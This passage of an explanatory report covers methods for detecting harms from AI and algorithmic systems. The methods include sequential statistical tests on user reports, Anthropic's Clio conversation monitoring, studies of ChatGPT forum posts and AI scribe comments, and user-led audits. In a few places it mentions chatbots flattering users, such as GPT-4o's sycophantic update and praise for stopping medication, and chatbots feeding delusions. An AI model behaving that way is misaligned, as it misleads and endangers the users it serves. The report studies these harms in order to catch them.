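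Here *x*_t is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. With β*u* = 0.2 and a stake of 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 20%, the gambler's average return is zero, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the share is lower, the gambler loses money on average. The gambler is therefore very unlikely to get rich unless the group's share is above the 20% limit.

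A theorem called Ville's inequality puts a number on this. When the bets are fair or unfavourable, the chance that the money ever reaches *k* times the starting amount is at most 1/*k*, however long the betting continues. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the test flags a group when the money reaches 29 / 0.1 = 290 times the starting amount. The threshold for ω is therefore

ln(|*G*| / α) = ln(290) ≈ 5.67

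Each of the 29 groups has at most a 1-in-290 chance of a false flag, so the chance of any false flag is at most 10%.

If the group's true share is 40%, a test with a constant stake of 0.5 would reach this threshold after about 80 reports. If the true share is 25%, only slightly above the limit, even the best constant stake would need about 770. In practice the true share is unknown, so the test adjusts the stake after each report based on the results of earlier bets.

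The number of reports needed grows slowly with the number of groups tested. Going from 29 groups to 29,000 would raise the threshold from 5.67 to about 12.6, roughly doubling that number. If two groups are equally over-represented, both tests will usually flag the larger one first.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai, Gradu and colleagues applied the tests to VAERS reports from 2021 of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed the reports to the tests in order of arrival, with α = 0.1 and 29 groups defined by age and sex. Researchers later established that the vaccines raised the risk mainly among young men. The table shows how many myocarditis reports, across all groups, each test needed before it flagged young men and teenage boys.

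| Group and threshold | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |
| Boys aged 12–17, β = 2 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |

Every test flagged men aged 18–29 first. The tests flagged boys later, partly because the FDA did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The result based on 34 reports is the least reliable, because that test's guarantee holds only with many reports, and 34 is few. The betting-style test took a month longer but kept its full guarantee.

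The researchers also shuffled the reports 100 times to see how much the order mattered. After 100 reports, with β = 2, the asymptotic test had flagged a group in all 100 orderings, the betting-style test in about 80 and the finite-sample Z-test in about 20.

A later review supported most of the reports. According to Physician's Weekly, Oster and colleagues examined 1,991 VAERS reports of myocarditis and found that 1,626 met the CDC's case definition. Men and boys accounted for 82% of the cases in which the patient's sex was known.

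The test alone couldn't have shown that the vaccine was responsible, because young men are more prone to myocarditis in general and might have been over-represented even if the vaccine had no effect. Oster and colleagues therefore compared the reports with the number of cases expected in each age group and sex. An AI scheme would need a similar comparison for any harm that also happens without AI, such as a mental health crisis.

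The researchers also knew which condition to look for. Doctors had published case studies early in 2021 that drew attention to myocarditis, and the researchers selected only reports that mentioned it. In a live system, someone would have had to pick out myocarditis from everything people report after a vaccination.

### Mortgage refusals

The mortgage experiment, which was harder, grew out of an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, that found large racial disparities in 2019 US loan approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted it as harm when a lender refused a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning that debt payments take up a manageable part of the person's income.

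No reporting scheme existed, so the researchers simulated one in three ways. In the "correlated" model, the probability that someone refused a loan would report it ranged from 10% for applicants in the worst financial position to 90% for those with healthy finances. In the second model, everyone who was refused reported it. The "anti-correlated" model reversed the probabilities of the first, so most reports came from people whose refusals were easier to justify.

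The table shows the results for the betting-style test, averaged over 100 random orderings. Each cell gives the number of reports before the first flag, followed by the true relative risk of the flagged group.

| β | Correlated | All refusals | Anti-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638; 1.70 | 519; 1.65 | 403; 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542; 1.77 | 1,073; 1.72 | 718; 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157; 1.82 | 2,714; 1.75 | 1,688; 1.71 |
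| 1.8 | 16,425; 1.98 | 9,977; 1.89 | 4,629; 1.76 |

(With correlated reporting and β = 1.8, one of the 100 runs hadn't flagged anyone after 40,000 reports.)

The test generally found groups that the lenders did refuse more often despite healthy finances. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test find groups with more severe harm, but it required 11 to 26 times as many reports. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid. If the test flags a group at 1.2 and again at 1.6, the administrator has a better idea of how serious the problem is.

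The choice of test mattered more here than for vaccines. With β = 1.2 and correlated reporting, the asymptotic Z-test needed 85 reports, and the group it flagged had a relative risk of 1.62. The finite-sample Z-test needed 2,002 reports, and at β = 1.8 it flagged no group in any of the 100 runs. The asymptotic test's relative risk of 1.05 with anti-correlated reporting and β = 1.6 may be a misprint, because the neighbouring figures are 1.47 and 1.58. If it is correct, the fastest test was flagging groups that were barely worse off than average.

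These results are better than the formula can guarantee. In the anti-correlated model, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. With *b* = 2.7 and β = 1.8, the formula guarantees only that a flagged group's relative risk is at least 0.67, so the group may face no extra harm. The test still found harmed groups because, in this data, the groups that lenders refused most often were also refused more often when their finances were healthy. A lender whose refusals differed between groups only for good reasons could trigger the same flags. Since lenders consider more than debt and income, even a true relative risk of 1.7 doesn't prove discrimination.

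The simulated applicants also reported far more often than real ones probably would. At one report per 100 applicants, the lenders' applicants would send about 1,830 reports a year. At that rate, and with the second model's figures, the first flag would come after about three and a half months with β = 1.2, a year and a half with β = 1.6 and more than five years with β = 1.8.

### When the user shares or reporting rates are wrong

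The test treats each group's share of users as known. Suppose the administrator believes a group makes up 10% of users when it makes up 15%. If its members are harmed and report harm at the same rates as other users, the group will send 15% of the reports. It will then seem over-represented by a factor of 1.5, and a test with β = 1.2 will eventually flag it. Collecting more reports makes this false flag more likely.

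The shares were approximate even for vaccines. The government's figures gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two. A chatbot company often doesn't know its users' race or exact age, and an outside organization knows even less. Some groups may also use the chatbot more than others. If a group makes up 10% of users but has 20% of the conversations, it may suffer twice the average harm per person even though the chatbot treats everyone alike. The administrator has to decide whether to compare reports with users or with conversations, because the two comparisons answer different questions.

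The value of *b* is even harder to establish, because the number of harmed people who stayed silent can't be determined from reports. If a group sends four times as many reports per person harmed as average, a flag at β = 2 guarantees only that its relative risk is at least 0.5. The opposite error is easier to overlook, because a group that is harmed at twice the average rate but sends half as many reports per person harmed will send exactly its expected share of reports, and the test probably won't flag it. The absence of a flag therefore doesn't show that a system treats a group fairly.

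Studies of city complaints suggest two ways to estimate reporting differences. The first, described above, uses duplicate reports of the same fallen tree to estimate how readily people in a neighbourhood report problems. The second, from *Scaling the Queue* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2026), combines residents' reports with government inspection ratings, which are far fewer but don't depend on anyone complaining. For a chatbot, experts could review randomly chosen conversations from each group as the equivalent of an inspection. A company could more realistically do this for a few common harms than for every harm, and use the results to choose *b* for the others, assuming that people report different harms in similar ways.

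### Groups and harms nobody thought to name

The tests can find only the groups and the harm on the administrator's list. Formal audits have the same weakness, but it is less severe here because the list can be very long. The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine, and an AI company could similarly compare model versions, languages or conversation lengths. But if a chatbot's worst effects appear only after several weeks, the tests could find this only if someone had thought to include conversation length.

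The guarantee no longer holds if the administrator adds a group because it stands out in the reports and then tests it on the same reports. Among thousands of possible groups, some will stand out by chance. The administrator can instead use early reports to suggest groups and test them only on later reports, but this delays the result.

### False, repeated and stimulated reports

Neither test can distinguish true reports from false ones. For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of users and has sent 100 of the first 1,000 reports, exactly its expected share. With β = 2, 29 groups and α = 0.1, about 230 false reports in the group's name would make the finite-sample Z-test flag it. One organised campaign could easily produce that many, so an administrator should verify a sample of the reports before acting on a flag.

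Honest reports can mislead too if a few people send most of them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments on an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments in a large US hospital system. Doctors left comments on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 comments. About 17% of the safety-related comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often.

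Those comments may all be accurate, but they are not independent evidence that the tool does worse in sleep medicine. The basic version of the tests assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same pool, so it would treat 67 comments mainly from one person as if 67 people had written them. Counting each person once would fix this but leave at most 55 data points. The researchers treat the comments as signs of problems, such as wrong medication names and doses, and don't try to estimate how common those problems are.

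Publicity can change who reports while a test is running. Once journalists write that a problem affects young men, young men and their doctors are more likely to recognise and report it. Reports made after a public warning are therefore weaker evidence of a pattern than the same number made before it.

### Tests that compare the present with the past

An extension called PuLSE avoids the need for user shares by comparing current reports with earlier ones. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied it to 137,154 posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. PuLSE first uses software to find recurring topics in the posts. It then tests whether a topic's frequency has risen more than 5% above its level before monitoring began, and the test can again be checked at any time. When the topics no longer describe new posts well, PuLSE learns a new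 set, which happened three times over the three years.

Monitoring posts about using ChatGPT for therapy would have produced an alert as early as 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

PuLSE doesn't require anyone to name a harm before collecting posts, but someone still has to choose which topics to monitor. The researchers chose therapy knowing that it had become important. Posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and it is unclear whether anyone would have seen those posts as a warning. Whether an alert occurred also depended on how the topic was described. With the topics PuLSE learned in March 2023, the therapy test never produced one.

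An increase in posts also doesn't necessarily mean an increase in harm. Many of the posts about therapy praised ChatGPT, and people post about what seems new or upsetting, not about everything they do. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, at least 30.5% of the complaints about it on the forum involved emotional support or attachment, while a study of ChatGPT usage found that such conversations made up only 1.9% of messages. Dai, Garcia and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected these users. It could also mean that attached users were much more likely to post, and we can't separate the two explanations without knowing these users' report-to-incidence ratio.

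The vaccine, mortgage and Reddit experiments all used past data, and in each the researchers knew which problem they hoped to find. PuLSE has come closest to live use, with a public website that analyses new posts every day, but its published alerts come from replaying old posts.

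## Can automatic monitoring of conversations replace user reports?

A company that runs a chatbot can search its conversations for failures instead of waiting for complaints, and a language model can read far more of them than any team of people could. Because the company knows how many conversations took place, it can turn a count of failures into a rate. Unequal reporting also matters less, because the model reads the conversations of people who would never report a problem. If this worked well enough, it could replace user reports, which are slower and more biased.

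Some problems are visible only in this data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. No user would have reported this activity, because the users were carrying it out themselves.

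The analysis is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations averaging about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each would cost $48.81. At that price, 10 million would cost about $4,900.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations without having staff read them. It works in five steps.

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
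2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
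5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category and work down to narrow ones.

Clio also discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained details that could identify a person or small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The language model that made these judgements had been 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. The protection isn't absolute, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) concerns ways of extracting private information from Clio's output.

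Discarding small clusters can also hide rare faults. A failure in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, and *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum cluster size in safety investigations, where a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Those investigations can find smaller patterns but give up much of the privacy protection.

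### What companies run in 2026

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. In 2026 the company let three outside groups use the system: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

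The groups received counts and cluster descriptions but no transcripts. Anthropic ran the analysis and decided which data to share. It asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method, but left the conclusions to them. The groups chose their questions and interpreted the answers independently, but a researcher who doubted a classification couldn't open the conversation to check it.

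OpenAI publishes regularly updated usage statistics under the name OpenAI Signals. By October 2025 it was also detecting signs of acute distress during conversations and passing those parts to models it considered better at responding. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a misuse-detection system for business customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) reports that the system looks for abuse spread over several sessions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, the system returns limited warnings without revealing the prompts or responses to OpenAI's staff.

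Apart from detecting distress, these OpenAI tools measure how people use a product or look for people misusing it. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, the user has done nothing wrong, so a system that catches spammers won't necessarily find the error. A company could use the same technology to look for such errors.

Automatic monitoring also covers only some conversations. Anthropic's pilot and its published Clio results left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through the API, so neither can be used to detect a fault that appears only in another company's product.

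### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't record what happens after the conversation ends. The Stanford group classified 12% of conversations involving an actionable task as high-stakes, meaning the work could have substantial legal, financial, professional or personal consequences. But Captain Compliance points out that the study can't show whether people acted on Claude's answers or whether the advice was correct. Similarly, a log can show that a chatbot gave a voter the wrong registration deadline, but not whether the voter missed the election.

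It is also hard to tell from a log whether someone felt harmed. Someone may thank a chatbot that is feeding their delusion, or swear at one only because its formatting annoys them. The Oxford group asked Claude to infer users' feelings from their messages, and Anthropic dropped one of its questions because poor wording had probably produced misleading clusters. Anthropic also asks people directly. In December 2025, it introduced Anthropic Interviewer, which uses Claude to interview people about how they use AI and how it affects them (Anthropic, 2025). The company says it built the tool to complement its analysis of conversations.

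People who never use the system, such as a user's partner or a doctor's patients, don't appear in its logs as users. A patient may be the only person who knows that an AI-written medical note is false.

Finally, a classifier detects only the kinds of problems it was built to detect. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio partly to get around this, since nobody has to name the clusters beforehand. But someone still chooses the question that Claude answers about each conversation. If the question is what task the user wanted done, Clio will probably group a conversation in which the chatbot praises someone for stopping their medication with other health conversations. To separate it, an analyst would have to suspect flattery already and ask whether the chatbot agreed too readily. In April 2025, public complaints helped OpenAI discover GPT-4o's sycophancy, even though the company already had the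 conversations.

Outsiders usually can't inspect conversation logs, so they have to rely on what people write elsewhere. Two studies show how much they can learn from this.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

The hospital study by Dai, Huang and colleagues analysed 467 comments that doctors typed into Abridge, an AI scribe, between June 2024 and October 2025. Software turned the comments into embeddings and grouped them.

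The software's first attempt grouped the comments poorly. It left 148 comments outside any cluster, although many clearly concerned safety. One cluster consisted of 22 comments praising the scribe for getting the "s" right in "Restless Legs syndrome", and another of 15 comments that just said "comprehensive". The researchers removed 77 comments that they judged unrelated to safety and grouped the remaining 390 again, which gave clearer results.

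The largest cluster, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong names and doses and inadequate instructions for reducing a dose gradually. Another 59 concerned missing parts of discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery. In 37 comments, doctors said the scribe had attributed statements to the wrong person or confused who was present. About a quarter of the 390 "safety-related" comments were mainly about wording or formatting, so that label is broad.

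The researchers also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other scribes. Some doctors said the notes were accurate and needed little editing, while others reported invented diagnoses and examination findings. The survey was useful because a comment about one faulty note doesn't show what the doctor thinks of the tool overall.

Neither source can show how often the scribe makes a dangerous mistake. Doctors may correct an error without reporting it, so the 99% of appointments without a comment were not necessarily free of errors. Comparing the scribe's drafts with the doctors' final notes would reveal many of these corrections. Many edits would only change the style, but the comments suggest which ones to look for first, such as changes to doses. An error the doctor never noticed would appear in neither the comments nor the edits.

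### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues studied posts by 89,346 people. About half of each day's posts came from people posting for the first time, so the posts, unlike the scribe comments, didn't come mainly from a few enthusiasts.

The researchers turned the posts into embeddings and used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned 128 recurring topics and described each post with up to four of them. They removed topics that were too general, too rare or irrelevant to their study, which left 86. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labelled the posts for each topic, taking the majority of three votes.

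Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares grew faster from 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

The date is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers' model allowed a trend to change only on the dates of 12 major releases, so it couldn't have placed the change on an ordinary day in April or June. OpenAI also introduced a memory feature in April 2024, which could have encouraged more personal conversations. The researchers don't claim that GPT-4o caused the increase.

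Therapy and companionship were fairly separate topics. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 carried both labels. Among posts with just one of the two labels, 6.6% of those about companionship complained of a recent drop in quality, compared with 1.0% of those about therapy. A company that put both groups into one "emotional use" category could miss that replacing a model affects them differently.

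Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people programmed less with ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that this use had become too ordinary to post about, or that people had moved to specialist forums. Reddit's users also tend to be younger, whiter, more male and more educated than the general population.

The October 2024 alert described in the previous section would have come after other signs that people were turning to ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its GPT-4o documentation in August 2024, and some newspapers were covering chatbot therapy by late October. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been tracking such use for about a year, so it may have known as early as the forum could have revealed it. Monitoring the forum would mainly have let outsiders measure the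 trend without OpenAI's permission.

### How automatic grouping goes wrong

Clio and both studies use software to sort free text into categories, and each step can introduce errors. When people at Anthropic checked Claude's summaries against 100 random conversations, 93% of the summaries were accurate. The main error was omitting some of the user's requests in long conversations about several topics. Such omissions matter for harms like delusions, which can develop over weeks of conversation.

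Clio can also put conversations in the wrong group. Anthropic's reviewers found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. In tests on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% of ordinary ones in the right category but only 84% of those about harmful subjects. Claude wrote these test conversations, so real ones may be harder to sort.

A language model can misdescribe a cluster of comments even when the grouping is reasonable. In the scribe study, people and GPT-4o each summarised 32 comments about the assessment and plan section of a doctor's note. The people wrote that information was missing or disorganised, while GPT-4o mainly reported repetition and requests for a different layout. A hospital might treat missing or disorganised information as a safety problem, but repetition and layout as matters of taste.

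Comparing several grouping methods is a useful but limited check. When Dai, Garcia and colleagues repeated their analysis with k-means, 83 of the 128 topics had a single close match, most of the others had split or merged, and six had no counterpart. The therapy topic appeared with every method they tried, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. But all the methods used the same embeddings, so errors in the embeddings could affect all the results.

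A stronger check is to have two people independently code a random sample, including texts the model left unlabelled, without seeing the model's answers. If they often disagree, the category is probably too vague for a model to apply reliably either. The scribe researchers handled their survey this way, with a third person to help settle disagreements. Anthropic's reviewers had an easier task because they saw Claude's summary and judged whether it was accurate.

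Overall accuracy is a misleading score for rare categories. If 3% of posts are about therapy, a model that never applies the "therapy" label is right 97% of the time. The useful figures are recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

Precision can be very low for rare harms. Suppose a harm occurs in 1,000 of 10 million conversations, and a classifier finds 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. Analysts can correct for this with

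true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

but the correction is fragile. If they believe that the false-positive rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, they will estimate a harm rate of 0.12%, about 12 times too high. Having people review a random sample of the flagged conversations is safer. In this example, they would find about nine real cases in every 1,000 they read.

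The same problem affects OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce that figure even if nobody had such signs. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

### Using reports and logs together

Automatic monitoring can replace user reports for counting a known harm that is visible in the text, if people check the classifier. It is a poor replacement for user reports when the goal is to discover new harms or learn what happened to someone after the conversation.

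| Source | What it can establish | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | That someone experienced a problem, and what happened afterwards | How common the problem is |
| Company logs | How often a defined behaviour occurs in the conversations covered | Consequences outside the conversation, or harms nobody thought to look for |
| Public posts | What people choose to discuss, and how that changes | How common something is among all users |
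| Surveys and interviews | How people feel about a system and what they did with its answers | Harms that people didn't notice or won't discuss |

The delusion cases show how reports and logs can work together. Families identified the problem, and OpenAI later used its logs to estimate how large it might be. The estimate alone wouldn't have shown how the conversations affected a marriage.

Companies can also use logs to estimate the reporting rates needed for the statistical tests in the previous section. If a company receives 20 reports of a fault and estimates from its logs that 4,000 people experienced it, about one person in 200 reported it. Repeating this for each language would show whether, for example, Spanish speakers report less often than English speakers who experience the same fault.

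Reports can in turn expose a weak classifier. Suppose users report 40 conversations that experts confirm were harmful, and the company's classifier had flagged only 12 of them. Its recall on those cases is 30%, so an estimate of harmful conversations based only on its flags is probably much too low. The 40 aren't a random sample of all harmful conversations, but the company can add the 28 missed ones to its tests.

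## How can users and experts run an audit together?

Users know what they wanted from a system and can often explain why its answer was harmful. Experts can add what users usually lack, such as a large sample, a fair comparison or direct contact with the developer. Several projects combine the two, and they differ mainly in how much the users decide.

| Project | What users decide | What experts supply |
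|---|---|---|
| IndieLabel, for a comment filter | Which topics to examine, and which comments are toxic | The comments, predictions of the user's ratings, and charts |
| WeAudit, for image generators | What to test, and which images are harmful | A sequence of steps, worked examples and a place for discussion |
| MonitrLLM, for chatbots | Which conversations to report, and whether each one succeeded | A form, storage and analysis |
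| RegretsReporter, for YouTube | Which videos they regret watching | A browser extension and analysis |
| FairFare, for ride-hailing apps | Whether to share their pay records; a drivers' union helped choose the question | Data collection and calculations |
| Bias bounties, for a model the organiser picks | Which biases to look for | The model, the scoring rules and the prizes |

### IndieLabel

Someone who suspects that a comment filter is unfair to their community would normally have to rate thousands of comments to test that. IndieLabel, a web tool from Stanford University, reduces the number to about 20. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) used it to audit Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as The New York Times and El País have used these scores to flag, label or reject comments.

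Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes how an audit works.

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel predicts how the user would rate thousands of other comments. The user can rate more comments to improve the predictions.
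3. The user picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a string of words.
4. A chart shows where Perspective's scores on that topic match the user's predicted ratings and where they differ.
5. The user reads the comments behind the chart, selects examples and writes a report for the developer.

The predictions rely on collaborative filtering, a method that many websites use to recommend films. Perspective's training data include each person's individual ratings of comments. If a user's 20 ratings resemble those of certain earlier raters, IndieLabel predicts that the user would rate the other comments much as those raters did.

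Lam and colleagues tested the tool with 17 people who had no technical background. Participants took about half an hour to audit several topics. They independently found the same sorts of problems as earlier formal audits, which had shown, for example, that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to text containing racial or gender identity terms and to phrases associated with African American English. They also reported two problems that had received less attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce a stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

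Some of the new findings were close to old ones. Stanford HAI lists over-flagging of comments about race among the topics experts had overlooked, but earlier audits had already found a problem with racial terms. The study is still good evidence that people without technical skills can document a pattern across a whole system. It had 17 participants and covered one well-studied filter, so it can't show how often such people would find something new.

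The predictions can also be wrong. Suppose a topic contains 2,000 comments, and the user disagrees with Perspective about whether 200 of them are toxic. If IndieLabel mispredicts the user's judgment on 10% of those 200 comments and 10% of the other 1,800, its chart will miss 20 real disagreements and show 180 real ones alongside 180 false ones. Half of the disagreements on the chart will then be prediction errors.

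The user can catch the false ones by reading each comment before reporting it, but won't see the 20 that the tool hid. The predictions are probably least accurate for a user whose views few of the original raters shared, and that may be the kind of user the audit needs. Rating more comments on the chosen topic would help.

Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public version of IndieLabel in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. This version sends users' reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of faults in AI systems. Lam told Stanford HAI that an audit like this doesn't need the developer's cooperation. However, an outside host needs a suitable dataset and has to rely on public pressure to get anything changed.

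### WeAudit and MonitrLLM

IndieLabel works because a comment filter produces one score for each comment. An image generator or chatbot can produce endless different outputs, so nobody can collect them all beforehand and predict a user's opinion of each one.

WeAudit (2025), which researchers developed with users and industry practitioners, guides people through an audit of an image generator in two loops. In the "Investigate" loop, users explore possible prompts and inspect the images. In the "Deliberate" loop, they reflect on what is harmful, write a report, discuss it with others and verify the findings. Users can move back and forth between the loops, for example by returning to the generator to test something they learned from the discussion.

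Users also learn from worked examples and from seeing what other people have tried. Park and colleagues report that, in a several-week field study, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Practitioners considered the reports actionable and wanted to use them in their regular evaluations. Their interest is encouraging, but evidence that companies fixed the faults would be stronger.

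The reflection step probably helps make the reports usable. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that flagging a recommendation as stereotypical wasn't enough, because the team also needed to know why people thought so before it could design a fix.

MonitrLLM is a browser extension that collects a user's explanation together with the full conversation (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026). In a five-field form, users describe the interaction, state its purpose, say how it went, paste a link to the conversation and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. A community that adopts the tool can change the questions.

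In a two-week pilot, 26 US college students submitted 206 reports about ChatGPT. The researchers could analyse only 194 of them, because users had deactivated some of the links. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet the students hadn't achieved their goal in 23.1% of the conversations. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have missed many of these failures.

Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. Ojewale and colleagues take this as a sign that long conversations often reflect difficulty, though a company might count them as engagement. Length may not cause the failures, since people keep trying when the first answer is bad. Students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23.1% isn't ChatGPT's general failure rate.

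In this pilot, the students chose their own tasks and judged the outcomes, but the researchers wrote the questions and the categories of failure. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops that involved users earlier, with educators in Hawai'i sketching the auditing tools they would want for generative AI. Each group drew what a teacher was using AI for, which cultural misrepresentation worried them, and what the tool would have to reveal before they felt comfortable using the system. Asking what the tool would have to reveal is useful because a teacher can answer by deciding not to use the system, an option that a form for reporting faults doesn't offer.

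### Disagreements about fairness

Some disagreements remain even when everyone has seen the same output. IndieLabel's participants disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected only when a comment used it to insult someone, while others thought it had no place in their community. More data can't settle this, so the developer has to choose a rule and should be able to explain it.

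In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied how people without technical training think about such choices. They recruited 110 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant assessed up to three of 13 government systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. For each one, participants said what the system might overlook, how risky a mistake would be, which groups it might harm and whose interests its designers should put first.

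The participants only read descriptions of these systems, so they couldn't have found an actual malfunction. The study can test whether they distinguish serious risks from minor ones, and they did. On a five-point scale, their average risk rating was 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy. Their ratings also rose with the researchers' severity ratings, but only by 0.14 points per step.

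In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers had also identified as vulnerable, but on average they named only about half of the groups on the researchers' list for each system. They usually recognised risks related to race or national origin. Where the researchers had identified other risks, participants named parents in only 29% of cases, older or younger people in 43% and gender in 50%. These figures measure agreement with the researchers, who may have missed some groups themselves. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a varied group of volunteers will identify every vulnerable group.

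Jackson and colleagues conclude that good auditors expose conflicts between values as well as find errors. In their survey, for example, 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs. Some may have been torn between the two principles, while others may have found the second statement confusing. Answers to a questionnaire about personal values didn't predict how risky people thought the systems were. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can judge what is at stake than that they can resolve conflicts between values.

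The researchers also showed participants a worked example featuring Eric, a fictional social worker concerned with housing and employment, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged participants to think about social equity. Participants had passed a short test on AI bias, so people who knew less about it might have answered differently.

### RegretsReporter and FairFare

Other projects use volunteers' everyday data to measure something a company hasn't published. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, described earlier, let people decide what counted as a regrettable YouTube video. More than 37,000 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them, or about 4%, submitted 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

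YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. That figure alone is not very informative, because YouTube had stated in 2018 that recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing time. Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is a more useful comparison. Reports were also 60% more frequent in countries where English is not a primary language. Volunteers for a Mozilla project may be more critical of YouTube than most viewers, but this affects the total number of reports more than the comparison between recommended and searched-for videos.

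In a second study, published in 2022, Mozilla ran an experiment in the volunteers' browsers. It added a button to YouTube for rejecting recommendations and randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. For each group, the button sent YouTube a different type of feedback, or none. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective type, preventing 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. Users had long suspected that these controls did little, and random assignment let the researchers measure each one's effect while people used YouTube as usual.

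FairFare began with a question from labour organisers. Researchers worked with a Colorado drivers' union to estimate the "take rate", the share of a passenger's fare that a ride-hailing company keeps. Drivers can see their own pay but can't easily tell whether a bad trip is part of a pattern. Over 18 months, 45 drivers shared records of more than 76,000 trips.

That is many trips but few drivers. If some drivers work at unusual times or in unusual places, adding more of their trips won't make the sample more representative. The records are still strong evidence of what happened to those 45 people, and the union could use them. Organisers said FairFare influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 Colorado law requiring more transparency from the companies. This is their own account, and FairFare's influence is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign.

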